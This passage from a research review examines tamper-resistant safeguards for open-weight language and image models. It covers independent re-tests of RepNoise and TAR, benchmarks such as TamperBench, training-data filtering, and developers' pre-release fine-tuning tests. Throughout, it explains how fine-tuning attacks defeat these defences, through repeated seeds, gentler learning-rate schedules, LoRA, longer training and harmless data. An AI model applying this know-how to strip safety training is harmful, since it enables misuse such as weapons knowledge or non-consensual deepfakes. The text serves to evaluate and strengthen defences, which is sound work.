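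The other was TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The re-tested version is meant to keep a model from regaining knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Like IMMA, TAR simulates attacks and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail, but each simulated attack lasts several steps. The usual test is a set of multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for the dangerous knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%, and the original model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored about 71%.

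Qi and colleagues first ran each of the developers' own attacks five times with the same code, data and settings, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the training examples. The original RepNoise code had no randomness, so it would have given the same result every time. With shuffling, the published scores fell within the range of the five runs. However, at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an attacked model with no defence.

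TAR failed in a similar way. Its developers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third restored accuracy to about 45%. In the best of five runs, each attack raised accuracy above 60%. The original reports were therefore accurate for the runs they described, but an attacker could succeed by trying again.

The attacks also worked more often and more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training programs with a widely used public one, and RepNoise then offered no visible protection. The RepNoise program had trained the attacker's model to predict the questions and the blank filler at the end of each example as well as the harmful answers, which may have weakened the attack. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data for the defence and the attack, but the models with and without RepNoise still did not differ significantly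 in a repeat with separate questions.

The most revealing change to the attack on TAR was to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate rises and falls during training. In a failed attack, the loss spiked sharply in the first few steps, where the gradients were so large that the early updates probably damaged the model. Qi and colleagues therefore tried a schedule that made smaller updates at the start. The loss then fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy with about the same amount of computation. So at least part of TAR's resistance came from unstable training, which an attacker can notice and correct.

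Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against attacks with different learning rates, schedules, optimisers and batch sizes, and added attacks that had broken earlier versions of it. But 20 of the 28 biology attacks that Qi and colleagues counted were variations of one approach on the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, which both teams found could largely defeat TAR.

An average over such a list hides the failure. Suppose that 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average is

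$$\frac{26\times 25+2\times 65}{28}\approx 28\%$$

which looks like almost perfect protection, although anyone who picks LoRA gets most of the knowledge back.

Some of the knowledge was available without any attack, and the first TAR model's starting score looked low partly because of the test format. The model scored 24% in the standard format and 40% when the prompt began with the marker that normally opens a text. Accuracy rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues used the model's usual chat format and read the answer from its full reply.

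Changing the data gave similar results. After training on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely resumed answering harmful questions, and the TAR model recovered much of its accuracy after training on material that TAR was never meant to remove. The training took the same order of magnitude of computation as the RepNoise developers' own tests. As with image models, in which erased celebrities and golf balls return after training on other pictures, these results suggest that the defences had mostly suppressed the models' knowledge.

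### What the developers changed

In October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) announced in their public code repository, *tamper-resistance*, that they had found contamination in the data meant to preserve TAR's harmless abilities. According to Qi and colleagues, the contamination consisted of biology-related examples. Tamirisa and colleagues trained a second model without the contaminated data and asked people to use that one for evaluations.

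The second model fixed the weakness to prompt format, with accuracy between 24% and 28% in all four formats that Qi and colleagues tried. It was still vulnerable to changes in seed, training code and schedule, which were all tested on this newer model. It also often gave garbled answers to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is.

The table shows some wider effects, in percent, before any attack. The last two rows give the share of harmful requests the model answered, so lower is better there.

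| Test | Original Llama 3 | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

Tamirisa and colleagues had used MMLU to check general ability. The MMLU score alone suggests that TAR causes a moderate loss of ability, but the mathematics score shows that the model almost stopped working on some tasks. TAR also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general, perhaps because the extra training weakened its original tendency to refuse.

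The claims for TAR have become more modest. Qi and colleagues quote a claim of resistance for up to 5,000 steps and tests with 28 attacks, but in a version of the TAR paper from February 2025 the figures are hundreds of steps and 26 attacks. The RepNoise team does not seem to have published a reply, but Domenic Rosati, who led that work, gave feedback on the re-test and later worked on the proof that an attacker can undo defences that only slow training down.

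Both defences have some merit. Some of the original attacks on TAR still failed in some runs, so a careless attacker who tried only once might have given up. Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may increase the effort an attack requires and could be useful against accidental damage to safeguards. They object to presenting this as protection against a determined attacker, who can make five attempts with only five times the effort of one.

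### Training for longer

Repeated runs and a better schedule improve the attack without lengthening it. Zloczower and colleagues instead kept the attack the same and ran it for longer.

They expected defences to weaken because of how developers build them. They surveyed fifteen, and found that each one assumes an attacker of limited reach. Some train the model to stay safe under any small change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$:

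$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{c}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model gives safe and useful answers, $L_{\text{c}}$ is its loss on ordinary tasks and $\lambda$ is a weighting. Others, including TAR, simulate an attack and penalise a bad outcome:

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

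where $R$ is the penalty at the simulated end point $\theta'$. IMMA has essentially this second form. The remaining defences either remove useful structure from the model's internal response to harmful inputs or link harmful training to a loss of general ability. In the first formula, the attacker can leave the set $\Delta$ by training for long enough, and in the second they can train beyond the simulated attack. This explains why protection might run out, but doesn't prove that it must, since a defence could in principle hold well beyond the region it was trained on.

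Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). The attack was LoRA fine-tuning on 9,000 pairs of harmful requests and answers for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. They ran it at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on the undefended versions.

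They saved each run at 21 checkpoints, most of them early. At each checkpoint, a second model rated the usefulness of the answers to 1,000 new harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured general capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale. This average is more informative than the count, because the smallest rise was only 0.022, and a defence with such a small rise has hardly failed. Stronger evidence comes from Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the defences made almost no difference to harmfulness after three epochs. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended control ended at 0.528.

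The four runs below, all at the highest learning rate, show how much the outcomes differed.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | – | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | – | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

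The attack on Vaccine produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the released one. The attack on CTRAP produced a very harmful model and reduced its capability from 0.574 to 0.501, far short of the collapse that CTRAP is supposed to cause under harmful training.

The result for VAA on Qwen3 is more favourable to the defender. By the end, the model scored close to chance on the capability questions, most of which had four options. But its harmfulness had peaked at 0.363 before falling to 0.241, and an attacker would search the earlier checkpoints for the best combination of harmfulness and capability.

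VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception to the general failure, with harmfulness never rising above 0.069 at any checkpoint or learning rate. However, the defence had already reduced Zephyr's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. VAA also failed to keep harmfulness low on other models, so it is hard to attribute the Zephyr result to the method alone.

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most current defences delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it. But in most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over roughly the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so even "delay" may overstate the defences' effect in many of them.

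They also list several limits. Each run used one random seed, and all used the same dataset and training objective. Chance is unlikely to explain 72 increases out of 72, but it could easily change the ranking of two defences with similar scores. Three epochs over the same 9,000 examples show the effect of more training, not of more varied data. They chose the settings for four of the six defences partly by using the capability questions, so those questions were not an independent check. They also adapted SAM-unlearning, originally a method for removing biological knowledge, to a different task, so its result is weaker evidence about the original method.

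Unlike RepNoise, none of the six defences works mainly by removing harmful information. Zloczower and colleagues also do not claim that VAA on Zephyr would survive an attack longer than the longest one tested.

### The same weaknesses in the image trials

The IMMA trials gave the defender more training than the attacker. Zheng and Yeh immunised against LoRA for 1,000 steps with one picture at a time. The attacker trained on 20 pictures for 20 epochs, which is 400 steps if it also used one picture at a time. The gap for artistic styles held steady over this period, which is a good sign, but a real attacker could train for longer.

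They also used the same attack settings for every dataset instead of tuning them to each one. Given the re-test of TAR, a gap could plausibly disappear with a gentler start or a different learning rate, and the published scores don't rule this out.

Another problem with MIMA is that it stopped its attacks at a fixed point, which came very early for personalisation. Stopping early can matter a lot, since much of the resistance at step 50 in the meta-unlearning trials had gone by step 300.

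IMMA's simulated attack is another reason to run longer tests. Like IMMA, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. The loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low in later ones, so the attacker recovered quickly. TAR therefore rewards the model for being as uncertain as possible about the next word where dangerous knowledge is involved. With this change, the simulated attacker made little progress at any step.

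IMMA could have the same weakness, because it simulates only one step per round. APDM protected far better with 20 simulated steps than with five, which also suggests that short simulations miss some of what an attack does. However, carrying the attack over between rounds should help, and a finding about word prediction may not apply to noise prediction. Plotting the loss at every step of a long attack would show whether the resistance is concentrated at the beginning.

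Some recent papers still use very short re-learning tests. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) present TRUST, an erasure method that finds the weights most responsible for a concept and reselects them after every training step. They designed it mainly to resist prompts that trick a model into producing the erased concept, but they also tested re-learning. They took a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with nudity erased and trained it on 349 real images for 30 steps. The score of an unsafe-image detector rose from 0.276% to 0.375%, and they call the recovery negligible under this limited attack.

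That wording is careful, but the test was unlikely to find much. If each of the 30 steps used one image, the attack used fewer than a tenth of the 349 images. Erasure took 60 or 100 steps, depending on the version of TRUST, so the attack had at most half as many. The results also include no control model attacked in the same way, so we can't tell whether TRUST resisted the attack or whether 30 steps with these settings would have restored little in any erased model.

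Mansi and colleagues also ran the model at lower numerical precision, which has sometimes undone erasure in language models. The results barely changed. This check is useful and needs no training, but it does not make up for how short the re-learning test was.

### Attacks that the defence was not built for

An attacker does not have to use the method that the defender simulated. IMMA reports crossed trials, in which a model is immunised against one adaptation method and attacked with another, but shows the outcome only in example pictures. The results therefore cannot be compared numerically with those for matched methods, which are the best case for the defender. A developer who releases a model immunised against Textual Inversion needs to know how much protection remains when someone uses DreamBooth.

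TAR's simulated attacks updated all the weights, but LoRA, which limits updates to low-rank changes, was still among the most effective attacks against it. Changing how an attack updates the weights can therefore matter even when the training data and the goal stay the same.

*GIFT* never simulates an attack, so its trials with LoRA and DreamBooth both test it against methods that were not used to build its defence. Developers can also prepare for unfamiliar attacks by varying the attacks they simulate, as ResAlign does.

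All of these attacks fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study of three open language models, argues that resisting fine-tuning is only part of tamper-resistance. Somebody who runs a model on their own computer can also manipulate its prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources and doesn't change the weights. Some of the probes that recovered erased objects and styles from image generators, such as adding noise during generation, also involved no training.

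No one seems to have independently re-tested an image immunisation method, as has been done for RepNoise and TAR. The closest evidence comes from developers of newer defences who ran IMMA as a baseline. The SpecDef and *GIFT* trials both did this on models from which ESD had erased nudity, and IMMA limited the recovery in the SpecDef trial but not in the *GIFT* trial. Neither trial settles how good IMMA is, because developers have little reason to tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. A team with no defence of its own to promote could answer this fairly easily, since IMMA takes minutes to apply and the attacks need only a few dozen pictures.

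### Conditions for a fair test

A fair test requires the attack to succeed first on the control, by a standard set in advance, such as the target concept appearing in at least half of the control's pictures. If no amount of tuning makes the attack meet that standard, the result belongs in a list of failed attacks and not in the defence's average.

The tester should then tune the attack again on the immunised model. If an attack fails, its loss curve may show what went wrong, as it did with TAR. The tester should report the number of tuning attempts along with the number of steps and pictures, because it is part of the attack budget. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of a safe, which may certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Such a claim is useful because a buyer knows exactly what it covers.

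Several random seeds are necessary, and five may be too few to establish that an attack doesn't work. Suppose that all $n$ runs of an attack fail. The highest success rate still compatible with this, at 95% confidence, is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If the true rate were 14%, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Sixty runs of a five-minute DreamBooth attack would take five hours, so time is not much of an excuse for doing only a few runs on image generators. Testers of large language models may not have the resources for as many runs, and should then make a correspondingly weaker claim. Test reports should give the worst result for the defender alongside the average.

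Some of the attacks and all of the attacker's pictures should be ones that were not used to develop the defence. It helps if somebody other than the developers chooses these attacks after the defence is finished, because developers tend to improve a method until it passes the tests they have. At least one attack should use only harmless data.

The tester should run the attack well past both the length of the simulated attack and the first flat part of the curve, saving checkpoints along the way, and judge the defence by the checkpoint that is best for the attacker. On a curve like that of VAA on Qwen3, scoring only the last step would make the defence look about a third better than it was at its weakest point.

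Finally, the tester should score every checkpoint for usefulness as well as harm, because the best checkpoint for an attacker is one that produces the target concept and still works properly. For an image generator, the pictures should show the right subject, follow new prompts and be of reasonable quality. The tester also has to measure how well the released model works before any attack, and whether an innocent user can still personalise it. Both measurements should cover several tasks, because a single task can miss damage like TAR's.

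## What standard benchmarks and released models add

Developers of defences usually choose their own attacks, data and scores, which makes it hard to compare one defence with another. A shared benchmark runs the same attacks on every model and scores the results the same way. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models, and tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering.

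### How TamperBench searches for the best attack

The models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and belong to the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five are protected versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, as the defences' developers released them.

Six of the nine attacks train a model on harmful requests and answers. These are full fine-tuning, LoRA, training on a French translation of the data, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, in which each training example also contains the kind of prompt people use to trick chatbots. Two attacks train on harmless text from books, to show what might happen by accident. The last attack optimises the embeddings of the prompt without changing the weights.

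For each of the eight attacks that involve training, a search program tries 40 combinations of settings on each model, using the results so far to pick each new one. It varies the learning rate over a thousandfold range, the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. That makes 320 training runs per model. The attack on the prompt embeddings takes seven or eight times as much compute per run, so Hossain and colleagues used one fixed combination of settings for it.

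A language model then rates the attacked model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 0, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are. The attacked model also answers 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. Hossain and colleagues discard every run in which accuracy fell by more than a tenth, and report the most harmful of the rest:

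$$H^*=\max\{H_i : U_i\ge 0.9\,U_0\}$$

Here $H_i$ is the harmfulness and $U_i$ the accuracy after run $i$, and $U_0$ is the accuracy before the attack. The limit excludes attacks that merely break the model. Without it, the most harmful run on one Qwen3 model cut accuracy from 59% to 18%, and a model that inaccurate would be little help to an attacker even if it never refused.

However, the search aims only for harmfulness, and the limit applies only afterwards. Some of the 40 runs may therefore use settings that damage the model, and an attacker who searched for harmfulness and accuracy together might do better. The limit also works badly for a model that a defence has already damaged. The released TAR model answered only 18% of the questions correctly before any attack, so the limit allowed it to lose 1.8 points, or ten questions, which is about as much as the score would vary by chance.

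### How the models and defences ranked

Each of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. One kind of jailbreak-tuning scored highest on 14 of them and averaged 0.84 across all 21. Full fine-tuning (0.82) and LoRA (0.81) did nearly as well, so an attacker doesn't need a special method.

| Model | Average over malicious attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
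| Qwen3 4B, base model | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 4B, after post-training | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B chat model, undefended | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B chat model with CRL | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B chat model with TAR | – | 0.76 |

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, seemed to make Qwen3 a little harder to tamper with. It had the opposite effect in the Llama family, so it is not a dependable protection.

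Small models can look more resistant than they are. The smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 on average and the largest 0.84, but they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). The small model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. In a brief test of larger models, a LoRA attack with just 64 examples reached 0.93 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

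CRL, which trains the model to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones, helped somewhat against harmless fine-tuning but hardly at all against deliberate attacks. The TAR model did better, still refusing 38% of the time on average after these attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, and only 24% when a more lenient grader accepted answers in the wrong format.

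Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. T-Vaccine and CTRL reduced the Llama models' accuracy from around 40% to below 10%, which is no better than guessing, and attacks still restored most of the harmfulness.

Some of these failures may be weak evidence about the original methods. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from RSN-Tune even when they ran its developers' own code. The loss of accuracy with CTRL also occurred when they trained on the same data without the defence, so the data or training settings are probably the cause.

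Another experiment shows how much a ranking depends on the attack budget. Hossain and colleagues limited the LoRA attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful, or about 20 examples. They then tuned Booster against this weak attack. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, tuning lowered harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, so a benchmark built around this attack would have made Booster look like a near-perfect defence for Qwen3. Against the full-strength attack, however, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defence and model in this experiment, with or without tuning.

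### What a shared benchmark leaves open

A benchmark fixes choices that developers could otherwise make in their own favour, such as the data, the score, the number of tuning attempts and the amount of damage that still counts as success. It cannot replace an attacker who studies one particular defence. *TamperBench* searches a fixed set of options that does not include a gradual warm-up of the learning rate. Such a warm-up allowed Qi and colleagues to get past TAR, so TAR's score of 0.76 may still make it look more resistant than it is. Similarly, no number of trials within this set would find how to reverse SpecDef's changes to the weights.

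Defenders can adapt too, because the code is public and includes a program for tuning a defence against a chosen attack. Future defences may therefore work better against the listed attacks than against real attackers. Adding new attacks every year, or keeping some secret, would help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that no existing toolkit covers the full range of tampering, which also includes merging models, pruning weights and storing them at lower precision.

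The published results also cover only safeguards that make a model refuse, not methods that remove knowledge, which are closer to concept erasure. They do not measure how well a protected model learns a harmless new task.

Image generators do not seem to have an equivalent benchmark for immunisation. The nearest is *M-ErasureBench* (2025), which covers concept erasure. The IMMA, MIMA, *GIFT* and APDM papers each use different concepts, prompts and measures, so nobody can rank all four methods from the published figures.

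The selection rule from *TamperBench* would carry over fairly easily to image generators. $H$ could be the share of pictures in which a recogniser finds the target, and $U$ could score how well the model draws other things. An attack would then not count as a success if it made the model produce only noise, or copy its training pictures whatever the prompt. An image benchmark would also need attacks tuned separately for each family of generators and a test of harmless fine-tuning.

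### Models that never learned the material

All the defences in *TamperBench* alter a model after its main training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed harmful material from the training data. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some after filtering out text related to biological threats.

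The filter first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strict version removed all of these documents, about 8% of the data in the main training phase and 9% in the final phase. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the ones it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

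O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the same multiple-choice biology test as the TAR trials. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original version, so they kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. On these, the unfiltered model scored 44% and the mildly filtered one 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge, at 46% and 45%.

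The attack used 305 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subject, in two passes and about 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. Each run took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. They compare this with the largest budgets in ten earlier works that tried to bring out biological knowledge in language models:

| Work | Unique examples | Examples per step | Steps |
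|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 |
| Seven other works | 2 to 1,273 | 1 to 64 | 8 to 3,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 |

Four of the ten earlier works never went beyond 20 steps. However, comparing steps alone exaggerates the difference between attacks. The *Deep Ignorance* attack ran ten times as many steps as that of Qi and colleagues, but it processed 160,000 examples (steps multiplied by examples per step) to their 64,000 at most, which is at least two and a half times as many.

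The filtered models resisted tampering better than the alternatives in every test except one, which attacked the model's internal activations and used multiple-choice questions. The main alternative was circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a finished model's internal response to harmful text. Training on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

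This fits the earlier evidence that models retain knowledge that has only been suppressed. A filtered model has no such knowledge to recover, so the attacker's documents have to supply each fact, or at least enough for the model to infer it. That takes more data as well as more steps. The model still has a head start over one with random weights, because it has already learned English and general biology.

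Rosati, Carbo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since filtering slowed the attack on their model only slightly. But they measured accuracy on the attacker's own training questions, whose answers a model can memorise, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers and tested with separate questions. Filtering may therefore slow the learning of a whole subject much more than the memorising of particular answers.

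O'Brien and colleagues drew the filter's list of terms from the same 24,453 documents that they later used for the attack. This favoured the defence, because the filter was unusually well matched to the attacker's material. They used a single learning rate for the main attacks. In a side experiment, a gradual warm-up made attacks slightly more successful.

They admit that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the real obstacle. The biology dataset belongs to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect.

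Filtering also fails if the attacker can supply the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about biology papers when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by the same kind of prompt. Filtering also does not seem to work against tendencies such as toxic language, which require no precise knowledge.

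An artist's style or a person's face is probably more like these tendencies than like a field of biology, because a few pictures can convey most of it, as *Opt-In Art* showed for style. Learning from scratch is a serious obstacle only when there is a lot to learn, so it probably isn't one for a style or a face.

### What developers report before release

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of 16 prominent open-weight models. Ten were the most downloaded language or multimodal models released in 2025, as of October that year, with one per organisation. The other six were image and video generators, chosen mainly because people often use them to make deepfakes.

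Only one of the 16 models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, came with published fine-tuning tests. None of the documents mentions training a model to resist tampering. Safety filtering of training data was more common and was mentioned at least briefly for six of the ten language models and two of the six generators. Developers may have done more than they published, and the survey records only whether a report mentions a safeguard, not whether the safeguard works.

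*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an expert attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 practice challenges in computer security. The training was reinforcement learning, a form of attack that Rosati and colleagues' immunisation framework leaves out.

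OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In computer security it never beat o3, and it failed every simulated network intrusion unless it received hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

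Unlike the image trials, the study sets a level of capability that the attacked model must not reach. It does not test immunisation, since gpt-oss had no special protection against fine-tuning. A model with no resistance at all can pass if even the best attack tried leaves it below the threshold, and that pass holds only until somebody finds a better attack.

Wallace and colleagues point out that their attack may have fallen short, mainly because they had little specialised training data. They also compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that they had not fine-tuned, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do.

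OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Judging by a similar OpenAI model without those cuts, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtering made a clear difference. The results may differ because halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from.

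More developers may soon run such tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The framework cites Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of caution. Vetted security partners tried the model first, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework does not specify whether those evaluations included fine-tuning.

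Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four groups, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources like a developer's. They stress that the groups interact. Once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the modified model, ordinary users only have to download it. A test that assumes only a typical user's resources could therefore miss the attack that matters most.

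### How people adapt image generators in practice

This kind of sharing is already common with image generators. Hawkins and Russell (2025) analysed the public descriptions of downloadable model variants in *Deepfakes on Demand* and identified almost 35,000 made for deepfakes of identifiable people. Of these, 96% targeted women, and many had descriptions indicating that they were for making intimate images without consent.

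The people who made these variants often used LoRA, with as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes. Some consumer cards have that much memory, so many private individuals could carry out the attack. At 15 minutes each, a single card could have produced all 35,000 variants in about a year.

Laboratory re-learning trials match this fairly well in method and number of pictures, since both IMMA and *GIFT* were tested against attacks using 20 pictures per style. The personalisation trials, which come closest to making a deepfake, gave the attacker fewer pictures. The attacker had four to six photographs of each subject in IMMA's trials, and four to twelve in APDM's test with unseen pictures of a person.

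The difference in training time is larger. Zheng and Yeh scored MIMA's personalisation trials after 40 steps, which would take 12 seconds at the original DreamBooth's pace of about 1,000 steps in five minutes. The hardware and methods differ, but an attacker willing to spend 15 minutes could clearly train for many more than 40 steps.

Twenty pictures and 15 minutes are minimums, so many people probably use more. Public descriptions also leave out failed attempts and unpublished variants, so they cannot show how many settings somebody tried before getting a good likeness. That number is an important part of the attack budget.

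These figures help in judging a defence that only slows training. If immunisation slowed the attack tenfold, a 15-minute attack would take two and a half hours. That might deter someone acting on impulse, but one patient person could still make a variant and share it with everyone else.

No developer appears to have released an immunised image generator for general use. None of the documents for the six generators in Casper and colleagues' survey mentions immunisation, and the first version of Stable Diffusion came out before IMMA existed. The 35,000 variants are therefore evidence about what people do with unprotected models.

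If a developer released an immunised generator, researchers could count the harmful variants people made from it. But a low count would be hard to interpret, because anyone who wanted to make a deepfake could use an unprotected model that is already available.
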